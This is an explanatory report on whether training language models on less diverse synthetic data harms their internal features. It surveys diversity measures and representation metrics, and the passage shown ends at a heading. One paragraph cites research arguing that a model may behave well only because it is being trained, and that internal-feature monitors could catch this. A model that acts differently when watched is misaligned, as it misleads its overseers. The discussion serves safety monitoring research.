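# Does less diverse synthetic training data degrade a model's internal representations?

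## Synthetic training data, diversity and internal features

Synthetic training data is data produced by one model and used to train another. A large language model (LLM) learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, over trillions of tokens of text. At first, people wrote nearly all of that text, and developers collected it mostly from the web. Developers now add large amounts of model-written text, partly because it is cheap and partly because they can generate it on subjects where human text is scarce.

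Model-written text tends to vary less than human text. Diversity here means how much the items in a dataset vary in wording, meaning or structure, and it always depends on the measure used. A model's internal representations are the numerical encodings it builds as it processes a passage, and everything it can do with the passage depends on them. Training on less diverse text might produce representations that work on fewer kinds of material, or representations that researchers find harder to interpret. These are different kinds of damage, and it is possible that neither happens.

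### Where synthetic text comes from

The most common kind of synthetic data in pretraining (the long first stage, on general text) is probably rewritten web text. Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) describe the basic method in *Rephrasing the Web*. They took passages of at most 300 tokens from a public web crawl and prompted a small open model, Mistral-7B, to rewrite them in one of four styles: simple enough for a toddler, Wikipedia-like, terse and difficult, or question-and-answer. They then trained on real and rewritten text in a 1:1 ratio, because a model that sees only clean prose may handle typos and bad grammar poorly. The rewriting model changes only the style, so the synthetic text keeps the web's facts and range of topics.

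Unlike rephrasing web text, generating textbooks and problems requires the model to supply the content as well as the wording. Maini and colleagues note that this takes a model with enough world knowledge and carefully chosen prompts to keep the articles varied. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares the two approaches using one generator and seed documents from one web crawl, with training mixes that are 0, 33, 67 or 100% synthetic. The study varies the type and share of synthetic text, which is not the same as varying its diversity.

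Developers also use models to write questions with worked answers. To train *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a 550-billion-parameter open model, NVIDIA used the training questions of many public benchmarks as seeds for new questions in the same formats. The questions in one of NVIDIA's legal datasets are about whether the two sides of a lawsuit come from different US states. A program fills question templates with random names and with states and legal claims from two fixed lists, and a language model then rephrases the questions to make them more varied. The resulting dataset can contain a huge number of distinct sentences but very few distinct problems, so its measured diversity depends heavily on which of the two is counted.

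Adding the whole legal collection, which includes some real regulations, raised a smaller NVIDIA model's average on LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, from 64.6 to 74.7. This score measures the model's outputs, not its internal representations, and NVIDIA did not vary the diversity of the data. Some of the gain may also come from practice with the benchmark's format, since at least one dataset in the collection is named after it.

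Instruction answers are used in fine-tuning, a later stage where a model trains on example requests with good responses. Models now write many of those responses. Machine translation also produces synthetic data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) translated English web documents into twelve Indic languages and used a model to check the results.

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher, either by matching the teacher's output probabilities for each token or by training on text the teacher generated. Training on the teacher's text is a form of training on synthetic data, but matching its probabilities doesn't require any teacher-generated text. For example, NVIDIA (2026) reports that in the last stage of Nemotron 3 Ultra's training, the student generates its own attempts at a task and the teachers guide it token by token.

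### How much of it current models use

The best figures on the synthetic share of pretraining data come from developers who publish their data mixtures. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* charts the mixture for 20 trillion training tokens in two phases. Synthetic web text makes up 32.7% of the first phase and 26.2% of the second, and synthetic text in the style of fine-tuning examples makes up 14.7% and 17.1%. Weighted by phase length, these add up to about 46% of pretraining, or a bit over 9 trillion tokens. The true share is probably higher, because NVIDIA also lists synthetic code, math and science among the pretraining data, and the charts do not separate human from synthetic data in their code and math categories.

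*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives figures of a similar size. The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the Trinity models, of which about 6.5 trillion were rewritten web text, about 1 trillion multilingual text and 800 billion code. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a 20-trillion-token mix. If all the synthetic text went into that mix, it made up around two fifths of the mix.

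These token counts overstate how much new content the synthetic text adds. The rewriting method behind Trinity's data builds on *BeyondWeb* (2025). In that paper's standard setup, a small model trains on 10 billion tokens of good web text plus 10 billion tokens of rewrites of the same pages, while the baseline model trains on the original pages twice, so both get the same source knowledge. A page and its rewrite are more varied than the same page repeated, but almost certainly less varied than two different human-written pages. Whether synthetic data lowers the diversity of a training mix therefore depends on what it replaces.

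Developers can also train their models on another developer's synthetic text. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion training tokens in *Motif 3* (2026) come from NVIDIA's released Nemotron datasets. People wrote much of that text, but models generated the rest, and any quirks in their output are now in the training data of a second family of models.

The developers of the most widely used models do not disclose what share of their training data is synthetic. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data, along with specialised internal and third-party models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, confirms the use of synthetic text and images, some of them from models Anthropic has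 not released. Neither summary gives a proportion. AIAL, which tracks these summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency*, has found 80 of them and could find none for another 46 models that it thinks need one. It graded both the GPT-6 Astra and the Claude Opus 5 summaries D+ for usefulness.

Researchers use "generation" to mean one round of producing data with a model and training the next model on it. GPT-5.6 writing data for GPT-6 Astra is one example, though the training data still includes plenty of human text. Experiments usually run several generations in a row, with each round's synthetic data either replacing the old data (replacement) or being added to it (accumulation). Under accumulation, the original human text stays in the training data. The best-known concern about such loops is model collapse, a progressive loss of quality or variety over generations.

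### What goes on inside a model

A language model is a stack of layers. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 108 layers, and between them it represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers, called activations. Each layer takes this list as input and outputs an updated one. The pattern of activations at a given layer is the model's internal representation of that token in its context.

A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes in those numbers. For example, a middle layer of a model may have a direction, a weighted combination of the 8,192 numbers, along which activations are large for contracts and court rulings and small for recipes. If $h$ is the list of activations and $v$ is that direction, the dot product $h \cdot v$ measures how strongly the model represents the input as legal language. Later layers can use that signal to predict "hereinafter" rather than "here".

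One of two common ways to look for such a feature is to train a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations. Researchers collect legal and non-legal passages, record the activations at one layer, and fit the probe to tell the two groups apart. If it succeeds on passages it has not seen, the layer contains the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a burst of such work between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested layers for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. The survey also urges care in interpreting a positive result, since a probe can find information that the model never uses. A probe also finds only what the researcher thought to look for.

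The other way is to find the features without labels, which superposition makes difficult. A layer with 8,192 numbers can have at most 8,192 directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are *nearly* at right angles. A network can therefore encode more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. This works because most features are absent most of the time. Legal language and chess openings, for example, seldom appear together, so their directions can overlap a little without much confusion. Because of this overlap, no single number in the layer means anything on its own.

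A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling the overlapping directions apart. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i(h)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, and $a_i(h)$ is how strongly that entry applies. Training forces almost all the $a_i$ to be zero for any given token. Each entry is called a latent, and researchers interpret it by reading the texts on which it is active. Ideally, one latent is active on legal text and almost nowhere else. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers were using SAEs to extract features from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

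An SAE can split one concept, such as legal language, across several narrower latents (contracts, statutes, judgments). A general "legal" latent can also fail to activate on the passages that a more specific latent already covers. So when legal language appears spread across many SAE latents, the cause may be the model or the SAE.

### Two links in the argument

The claim that synthetic data degrades a model's internal features depends on two others. The first is that model-written data is less diverse than the human data it replaces, and the second is that training on less diverse data makes the features worse. The evidence for the first is very different from the evidence for the second.

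Researchers can test the first link, whether synthetic data is less diverse, without access to any model's internals. If a model rewrote a million contracts and the vocabulary shrank by a third, a word count would show it. *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai et al., 2024) gives a general reason to expect this kind of loss, arguing that developers mostly tune models for the quality of their outputs, at some cost to variety. But none of this shows that a model trained on the rewritten contracts would encode legal language any differently. It may need only a fraction of the original variety to form the same feature, and the rest of its training data may still include many court rulings written by humans.

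Testing the second link requires training models on datasets that differ in little besides diversity, then comparing their activations. A large difference between a model trained on a single contract template and one trained on a whole law library would show that narrow data can distort a feature, but not whether any synthetic dataset in real use is that narrow. The two links must also concern the same kind of diversity. If model-written text loses variety in wording, but features suffer only when data loses variety in topic, each link holds for one kind of diversity and the conclusion does not follow.

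Comparing a model trained on synthetic text with one trained on human text is useful in practice, but it doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. Synthetic text also differs from human text in its errors, length, difficulty and tone, and any of these could cause a difference between the models. If the synthetic text is used for extra training, the comparison also needs a matched real-data control, a model given the same amount of extra training on human text, because extra training on any text changes a model's features somewhat.

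Most published work on the second link measures only outputs. Havrilla and colleagues conclude from their survey that data quality matters most for performance on material like the training data, and diversity for performance on unfamiliar material. This is consistent with narrow data producing narrow features, but also with other explanations. For example, a model might have a good legal feature but fail on a new kind of legal task because its later layers never learned to use the feature there. Distinguishing between these explanations requires examining the model's internals. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) is one of the few works to attempt this for synthetic data, applying SAEs to models trained on their own output.

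### Two senses of "degrade"

A representation can get worse by becoming less general, meaning less useful on new tasks and unfamiliar text. It can also get worse by becoming less interpretable, meaning harder for researchers to read or to separate into the parts that stand for given concepts. A made-up example shows why one can happen without the other.

Training on less diverse synthetic data could produce a feature that is easy to interpret but doesn't generalize. For example, if a small model's only legal training text were 100,000 contracts from one template, all opening with "This Agreement", it could predict that text well by recognizing the template, with little or no concept of law. An SAE might then show a single latent that is active on every contract and on nothing else. On a transcript of a judge ruling from the bench, that latent would stay at zero, and a probe that worked perfectly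 on the contracts would do no better than chance.

A second model trains on contracts, statutes, judgments and testimony with widely varied wording. It might encode legal language as a dozen overlapping features, none of which covers the whole concept. A probe that uses all of them would easily recognise the judge's ruling, but a researcher looking for a single legal latent would not find one. Someone who scored the two models only on how neatly the SAE isolates legal language would pick the wrong one for almost any legal task.

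Loss of generality makes a model harder to adapt to tasks its developers did not plan for, since adaptation mostly reuses existing features. Loss of interpretability is a problem for people who inspect models for safety reasons. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests alone can miss serious failures, such as a model that behaves well only because it is being trained, and that monitoring a model's internals might help catch them. Such a monitor depends on a probe or latent that tracks the right feature. Further training on synthetic text could change the feature's direction but leave it just as distinct, in which case refitting the monitor should be enough. If the feature has instead split across dozens of weak latents, a refitted single-latent monitor will miss much of it, and the developer may need a probe that reads the whole layer.

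## Measuring the diversity of a text corpus

Testing whether synthetic text is less diverse than human text requires a measure of diversity. Researchers use dozens of them, and two measures can rank the same corpora in opposite orders. One reason is that "diverse" covers several properties. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) separates three. *Variety* is how many categories the data contains, *balance* is how evenly the items are spread across those categories, and *disparity* is how different the categories are from each other. A corpus of contracts, statutes and court rulings has more variety than a corpus of only contracts, but its balance is poor if 98% of it is contracts. Adding recipes would increase its disparity much more than adding leases.

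### Counting words and phrases

The measures that need the least computation count repeated words and phrases. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and the distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-grams in a corpus divided by the total number. "The tenant pays the landlord" contains five words, four of them different, so its score for single words is 0.8. Its four two-word runs are all different, so its score for pairs is 1. The score falls as a corpus grows, because common words keep recurring, so scores are comparable only between samples of the same length.

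Compression ratio is the size of a text file divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip, which replaces repeated strings with short references to earlier copies. A high ratio means a lot of repetition. The measure catches long shared passages, such as contract boilerplate, and doesn't require choosing a phrase length. But gzip only searches the previous 32 kilobytes, so it misses a passage that recurs a few dozen pages later.

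Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a machine translation metric that scores a translation by how many of its n-grams also appear in reference translations. Self-BLEU uses the other texts in the corpus as the references, so a high score means the texts share many phrases.

Vocabulary growth is the rate at which new words keep turning up. Researchers usually fit it with Heaps' law,

$$V(n) = K n^{\beta}$$

where $V(n)$ is the number of different words in the first $n$ tokens, and $K$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. For natural language $\beta$ is typically below 1, and a smaller $\beta$ means that the supply of new words runs out sooner.

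None of these measures accounts for meaning, so a thousand rewrites of one contract with different synonyms could score as diverse on all of them.

### Distances between embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. The most common embedding-based measure of diversity is the mean cosine distance over all pairs of texts in the corpus.

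Mean distance can rise only slightly even when a corpus covers many more topics. Suppose an idealised corpus has $k$ equally common topics, texts on the same topic have identical embeddings, and texts on different topics have a similarity of 0. Two random texts share a topic with probability $1/k$, so the mean distance is about $1 - 1/k$. Going from 10 topics to 50 only raises it from 0.90 to 0.98.

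The Vendi Score avoids this by giving a soft count of the distinct items. For $n$ documents, put the pairwise similarities into an $n \times n$ matrix with 1s on the diagonal, and divide every entry by $n$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of this matrix are never negative and add up to 1, so they can stand in for probabilities. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

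A term with $\lambda_i = 0$ counts as zero. Four identical documents have one eigenvalue of 1 and three of 0, so the entropy is 0 and the score is 1. Four unrelated documents have four eigenvalues of 0.25, so the entropy is $\log 4$ and the score is 4.

If the four texts form two pairs, with similarity 0.8 within each pair and 0 between pairs, each pair gives a block with 1s on the diagonal and 0.8 off it. Each block has eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, which become 0.45 and 0.05 after dividing by four. The entropy is about 1.018, and the score is $e^{1.018} \approx 2.77$. That seems about right for a set with two separate subjects and a little variation within each.

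| Four documents | Eigenvalues | Vendi Score | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two pairs | 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 | 2.77 | 0.73 |
| All unrelated | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 1 |

Fan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Combatting Dimensional Collapse in LLM Pre-Training Data via Diversified File Selection*, use eigenvalues in another way. They take the covariance matrix of the embeddings, whose eigenvalues are the variances along each of $d$ independent directions, and calculate the share that belongs to the $k$ largest:

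$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} \lambda_j}$$

A high share means that the texts differ along only a few directions, which Fan and colleagues call dimensional collapse. Similar calculations on a model's activations give their effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions they use. But the embeddings here come from a separate, fixed model, so the result describes only the data.

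### Clusters and SAE latents

*On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (Chen, Waheed and colleagues, 2024) measures diversity by having a language model cluster texts from the corpus. The model first proposes attributes that distinguish the texts in small random samples. It then uses the most frequent proposals as criteria to sort ten random texts into clusters and gives reasons for the sorting, and a further prompt removes unreasonable clusters. The score for each round is the number of clusters divided by the number of texts per cluster, so five clusters of two texts score 2.5 and two clusters of five score 0.4. The final measure is the average score over 5,000 rounds.

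The criteria are tailored to the corpus, an advantage over a fixed word count, but the small samples limit what the score can detect. In a corpus with equal numbers of texts on 100,000 topics, only about two of the 5,000 rounds would include two texts on the same topic. Yet in the paper's experiments, corpora with 300,000 topics generally scored higher than those with 100,000. Repeated topics can hardly explain this difference, so the score probably reflects broader similarities in subject or style.

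Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, measure a dataset's diversity by the features it activates inside a language model. They run texts through the model and a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and count a latent as present in a text if its highest activation exceeds a threshold. GPT-4o mini reads passages that activate each latent and judges whether the latent is relevant to the task. Feature activation coverage (FAC) is the number of relevant latents present in the dataset, divided by the number present in a large reference corpus for the same task. If the reference corpus activates 200 relevant latents and the dataset activates 150 of them, coverage is 0.75.

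A single text is enough to cover a latent, so FAC measures variety but not balance. It counts only features relevant to the task. FAC uses a model's internal features to measure the dataset, but it doesn't show how training on the dataset would change those features.

### Human and synthetic answers to the same questions

In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) applied several of these measures to human and model responses. They started from Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 requests with human-written responses, and collected new responses from twelve models of very different sizes.

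The human answers scored as more diverse on every measure, though the margins varied widely. On a lexical score based on self-BLEU, where 100 means no repeated phrases, human text scored 89.15 and synthetic text 79.60 (the scores listed for individual models average about 81.5). On mean cosine distance between sentence embeddings, human text scored 0.9713 and synthetic text 0.9507, a difference that Schaffelder and Gatt call modest.

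A gap of 0.02 so close to the top of the scale could reflect a large difference in content. In the idealised corpus above, a mean distance of 0.9713 corresponds to about 35 equally common topics, and 0.9507 to about 20. This conversion is crude, because a slight resemblance in style between all the synthetic sentences would also lower the mean distance.

The lexical gap, however, may be partly due to length. The models' answers averaged 243 tokens and the human answers 79. The per-model lexical scores measure repetition within single responses, and longer responses have more room for repetition.

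Vocabulary growth has a similar problem. According to the fitted curves, a million tokens of human answers would contain about 64,000 different words, and a million tokens from Llama-3.1-8B about 43,000. But the million tokens of human answers would also cover roughly three times as many questions.

The choice of measure also changes which model ranks as most diverse. Gemma-2-9B had the highest lexical score of the twelve models, 86.45, but the lowest semantic score, 0.9351. A developer who wants varied training data could choose it or rule it out, depending on which score they used.

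Schaffelder and Gatt then fine-tuned Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on three kinds of answers: human answers, answers from one Llama model, and a mix in which four models each answered a quarter of the questions. They used perplexity to measure how well the fine-tuned models predicted human answers held out from training, where lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens.

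| Answers used for fine-tuning | Perplexity on human text, 8B | Perplexity on human text, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 8.33 | 5.94 |
| Llama only | 11.04 | 5.86 |
| Four models | 6.88 | 4.42 |
| Human | 4.34 | 3.68 |

Here the synthetic answers came from models of roughly the same size as the one being trained. Mixing sources had a large effect on prediction but a much smaller one on the diversity of the fine-tuned models' responses. For the 8B model, the lexical diversity score within responses was 73.08 after training on Llama's answers and 75.49 after training on the mix, compared with 75.12 originally. Across responses, the score was higher after training on Llama's answers (53.74) than on the mix (52.99). Semantic diversity did not differ significantly.

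These results are about outputs and do not isolate diversity. The 8B model in the Llama-only condition trained on its own answers, while the mix included answers from three other model families with different styles and safety training. Learning to imitate those families might improve prediction of human text even if the mix were no more diverse. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of source diversity from the effects of mixing such different material.

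### Which measures pass a controlled test

Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding measures on datasets of 10,000 items whose diversity they controlled. In each series of five datasets, they changed variety, balance or disparity and kept the other two fixed. For variety, they raised the number of categories from 10 to 50. For balance, they shifted the distribution from even to one in which a single category held half the items. For disparity, they kept 50 categories but drew them from between 10 and 50 broader groups. They scored how well each measure ordered the five datasets by diversity using a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

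They ran the test on simulated points and on Wikipedia sentences, with topics as the categories. On simulated points, six measures averaged at least 0.9 on all three properties with little variation between runs. Four of the six, including the Vendi Score, did so at every number of dimensions they tried. On Wikipedia sentences, no measure met the same standard.

The best measure on Wikipedia was graph entropy, which is based on how evenly each text's distances to all the others are distributed. It averaged 0.88 over the three properties, while the Vendi Score averaged 0.77. Mean pairwise distance scored about half as high on Wikipedia as on simulated points, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. Schaffelder and Gatt's semantic figures are based on mean pairwise distance, so the small semantic gap between human and synthetic text is weak evidence that their content is equally varied.

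The recommendations depend on the property of interest:

| Property | Recommended measure | What it calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Chamfer distance or minimum spanning tree | Mean distance to the nearest other text, or total length of the shortest network linking all texts |
| Balance | Graph entropy | Evenness of each text's distances to the others |
| Disparity | Minimum spanning tree | As above |
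| No single property | Graph entropy, then the Vendi Score | As above, and the soft count of distinct items |

The recommended measure for disparity is still fairly weak, averaging 0.70 over three embedding models. This matters for synthetic data because a rewriting model could keep every topic and still make the texts on each one more similar. No measure responded to only one of the three properties, so a drop in the Vendi Score could mean that a corpus has lost topics, become less evenly spread across them, or come to contain more similar texts.

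The results also depend on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance tracked variety poorly with two of the embedding models and reasonably well with the third. As one would expect, the measures could not track topics with an embedding model built to capture writing style. The benchmark is limited to single sentences from English Wikipedia, and about 18% of the sentences in a checked sample did not clearly fit their assigned topic. It also doesn't test measures based on word and phrase counts.

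### Separating diversity from quality

A file of randomly chosen words has very few repeated phrases and compresses poorly, so by those measures it is extremely diverse, but it is useless as training data for most purposes. Any comparison between a diverse dataset and a narrow one therefore has to check whether the diverse one is also noisier or less well written.

Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model pick less likely tokens more often, is the easiest way to get more varied synthetic text, and it has this problem. Li and colleagues generated training data for a toxicity detector at five temperatures. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the generator, the detector's area under the precision-recall curve, out of 100, was 46.71 at a temperature of 0.4, 49.12 at 0.8 and 46.40 at 1.2. They suggest that the generator explores too little at low temperatures and produces off-target content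 at high ones.

Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, measure the two properties separately, by comparing a dataset with a reference dataset. Fidelity depends on how far each text is from the nearest reference text. If $A$ is the average of those distances and $\kappa$ is the average distance between reference texts, then

$$\text{fidelity} = e^{-A/\kappa}$$

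Diversity depends on how evenly the dataset covers the reference. Instead of matching each text to its nearest neighbour, the calculation finds the cheapest matching that uses every reference text in its proper proportion. If $W$ is the average distance in that matching, then

$$\text{diversity} = e^{-(W-A)/\kappa}$$

Suppose that half the reference texts are contracts and half are recipes, with distance 0 within each kind and 1 between them, so $\kappa = 0.5$. A dataset of only contracts has $A = 0$ and perfect fidelity, but half of its texts must be matched with recipes, so $W = 0.5$ and diversity is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. Random noise would be far from every reference text and would lose fidelity instead. The drawback of this approach is that diversity now means coverage of the reference, so good material that the reference lacks does not raise a dataset's score.

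Selecting for quality can also reduce diversity. Fan and colleagues examined several methods for choosing pretraining files from SlimPajama, a public corpus of 590 million mostly web-derived files. Some methods favour files that resemble Wikipedia and books, and one uses a trained model to rate writing style. The top 500 files chosen by these methods formed long, narrow bands in embedding space, with much of their variance in a few directions. The files narrowed less when they were rated on several qualities at once rather than on writing style alone.

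Using the top 500 files makes the comparison a little unfair to these methods, because files near the cutoff of a quality filter are probably more varied than the ones at the very top. For D4, a rival method that removes near-duplicates, Fan and colleagues used 500 random files from what remained.

They also propose a selection method that adds files one at a time to keep the variance as even as possible across directions. The resulting selection contained 1.5% of the files, about 9 billion tokens. Models with up to 1.1 billion parameters did better overall on nine benchmark tasks when trained on this selection than when trained on the full corpus, with 50 billion training tokens in each case. SlimPajama is not synthetic, but developers also filter synthetic text for quality, and similar filters could reduce its diversity further.

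### Whether measured diversity predicts performance

Three studies of synthetic data report that models trained on more diverse data perform better. All three measure performance by outputs, such as the share of correct answers, and none tests whether the models' internal features differ.

Wang and colleagues ran the cleanest of these studies, varying the number of distinct problems in a dataset while holding its size roughly constant. They started with the training portion of GSM8K, which has about 7,400 grade-school maths word problems. For each dataset, they took between 0.1% and 10% of these problems as seeds and had GPT-4.1 write structurally similar variants. The narrowest dataset has about seven seeds with 999 variants each, and the broadest has about 740 seeds with nine variants each. They told GPT-4.1 to use new names and settings every time, so even the narrowest dataset has plenty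 of surface variety.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small base model, on each of the seven datasets and tested it on held-out GSM8K problems. Measured diversity correlated with test accuracy at r = 0.973. The correlation with fidelity was −0.670 and not statistically significant. In a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy also rose with the number of seeds.

There are only seven datasets, all made in the same way, and counting their seeds would rank them in the same order as this measure does. The correlation is therefore stronger evidence about the number of distinct problems than about this particular measure. Each dataset also includes its seeds, so the more diverse ones contain more original GSM8K problems. That probably doesn't explain the result, because a synthetic dataset seeded from the whole training set, but containing none of the original problems, produced higher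 accuracy than the original training set did.

To study pretraining, Chen and colleagues extracted 620,000 topics from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write textbook-style passages about them, varying the number of topics, the number of passages per topic and the prompt. They added the passages to 34 billion tokens of real text and trained models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Average accuracy on common-sense and question-answering benchmarks rose with the diversity score from their clustering method. Prompts that asked for different styles and audiences gave the highest diversity scores and the best models. In the 350-million-parameter models, accuracy after pretraining levelled off at high diversity, while accuracy after fine-tuning kept rising.

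These datasets differ in repetition and writing quality as well as diversity. In the experiment on topics, the smallest dataset had 0.58 billion tokens and the largest 4.43 billion. Chen and colleagues weighted each up to 4.5 billion during training, so the model trained on the smallest dataset nearly eight times over and the largest about once. Repetition can't fully explain the differences in accuracy, because accuracy stopped improving or fell at the highest number of passages per topic, where there was less repetition. In a comparison of generators, GPT-4o's text was more diverse than GPT-3.5's and produced better models, but GPT-4o also writes better.

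Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between FAC and the performance of toxicity detectors. Word, syntax and embedding measures correlated only weakly with performance. To test the effect of coverage more directly, they generated sets of 200 training examples aimed at 30%, 60%, 90% or 100% of the relevant latents missing from the original data. Performance improved at every step, so it depended on the range of features covered and not just on the amount of data.

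Generating examples for the missing latents also produced effective training data. It raised the toxicity score from a baseline of 38.97 to 62.60, compared with 58.83 for the best of seven other synthesis methods. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 20.27%, compared with 11.26% for the best alternative.

Some of this advantage must come from relevance, since every example targets a feature that GPT-4o mini judged useful for the task. Still, the features were useful across models. Data built around features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised the toxicity score by 10 points in that model, 17 in Qwen2-7B-Instruct and 20 in Mistral-7B-Instruct.

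## Measuring whether a representation has become worse

Researchers compare the internals of two models by running the same texts through both and recording the activations at a chosen layer. This gives a matrix for each model, with one row per token or text and one column per activation dimension. Some measures describe only the geometry of these activations. They take little compute and need no labels, but they are the easiest to misread.

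### Effective rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its rows occupy. A little noise makes almost any activation matrix full rank, so researchers use a soft count instead. The singular values $\sigma_k$ measure how far the data extends along each of its main directions. Dividing each one by their sum gives shares $p_k$, and the effective rank is

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

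This is the exponential of an entropy, as in the Vendi Score. Four equal singular values give 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.56, because one direction dominates even though the data spans all four.

*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) proposed this number as a way to test image models without labels. A linear classifier can separate classes more easily when its inputs occupy more dimensions, so higher rank should mean better classification. Across 110 models, higher rank generally did go with better classification among models trained with the same method, including on image datasets they had never seen. But some high-rank models did worse than lower-rank ones, and Garrido and colleagues advise against using rank to compare models trained with different methods.

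Some researchers calculate effective rank from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values if the data is centred. Squaring gives the largest direction more weight, so the example above would give 1.33 instead of 2.56. The gap can be much larger in language models. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) measured a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 1,024 activations per token. One direction carried 99.5% of the variance, which is normal in healthy language models. The covariance version was 1.06, while RankMe was 120. After Wang rescaled every token's activations to the same length, the covariance version rose to 309.

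Rank can also rise as a model gets worse. Wang trained Qwen3-0.6B for 1,000 steps on either the human-written Dolly data or eight Dolly examples repeated throughout, and tested both models on the same 256 held-out texts. The model trained on eight examples had 75% higher loss (prediction error), yet its covariance effective rank was 329, compared with 175 for the other model. This happened in all three runs. A learning rate that was much too high also damaged the model. In that case, RankMe fell when Wang centred the activations first, but rose in two of three runs without centring.

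This experiment does vary diversity, but a set of eight examples is far narrower than any realistic training set. Training on a single category of Dolly questions, a much milder restriction, raised the loss by only 2% and the rank very slightly.

Training settings affect rank too. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small language models and mainly studied the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn final activations into token predictions. The best models usually had high rank, but so did many poor ones, and some low-rank models did well. Larger batches raised the rank without reliably improving performance. The rank of the final-layer activations varied little and did not explain differences in performance. A fall in rank after a switch to synthetic data is therefore hard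 to interpret if the developer changed the batch size at the same time.

### Narrow text makes any model look low-dimensional

Effective rank counts straight directions, but activations may lie near a curved surface. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on that surface. A rolled-up sheet of paper takes up three dimensions, but two coordinates are enough to find any spot on it. Researchers usually estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025) reports intrinsic dimensions of around 10 for embeddings that seemed to occupy about 60 straight directions.

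Measured intrinsic dimension depends heavily on the input text. With the models held fixed, Pedashenko and colleagues measured an average of about 8 for scientific prose and 10.5 for fiction and opinion, and texts with a more varied vocabulary scored higher. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared sentences that differed only in whether "and" or "that" joined the clauses. In all six models tested, the "that" sentences, which nest one clause inside another, had a higher dimension in the later layers. Longer inputs also tended to score higher.

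This can mislead research on synthetic data. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023) found that the embeddings of model-written text had a dimension about 1.5 lower than those of human text, which averaged about 9. Pedashenko and colleagues note that the gap is smaller for newer generators. If a researcher trains several generations of models and measures each one on its own output, the dimension may fall from one generation to the next. But the original model might show the same fall if given the same texts. The drop would then come from the text, and the features might be unchanged.

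The remedy is to measure every model on the same held-out human text, which has to include many kinds of writing. If it contains only contracts, the measurement will not show that a model has lost its features for recipes.

A lower dimension is not necessarily worse, even on identical text. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) studied 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. The dimension rose through the early layers and fell towards the end, and larger models tended to end at a lower dimension. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) treats a low effective rank as a sign that a model has removed noise, while Garrido and colleagues interpret it the opposite way.

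*Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé et al., 2026) gives a mathematical reason why both readings can be right. In its model, pretraining finds the main directions in unlabelled data and keeps some of them. A linear regression then learns a task from labelled examples using only those directions. If pretraining data is plentiful and labelled data is scarce, keeping very few directions works best, because each extra one gives the regression another way to fit noise. If pretraining data is limited, keeping more works better, because pretraining has not identified the useful directions reliably enough to discard the others.

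### Similarity between two models

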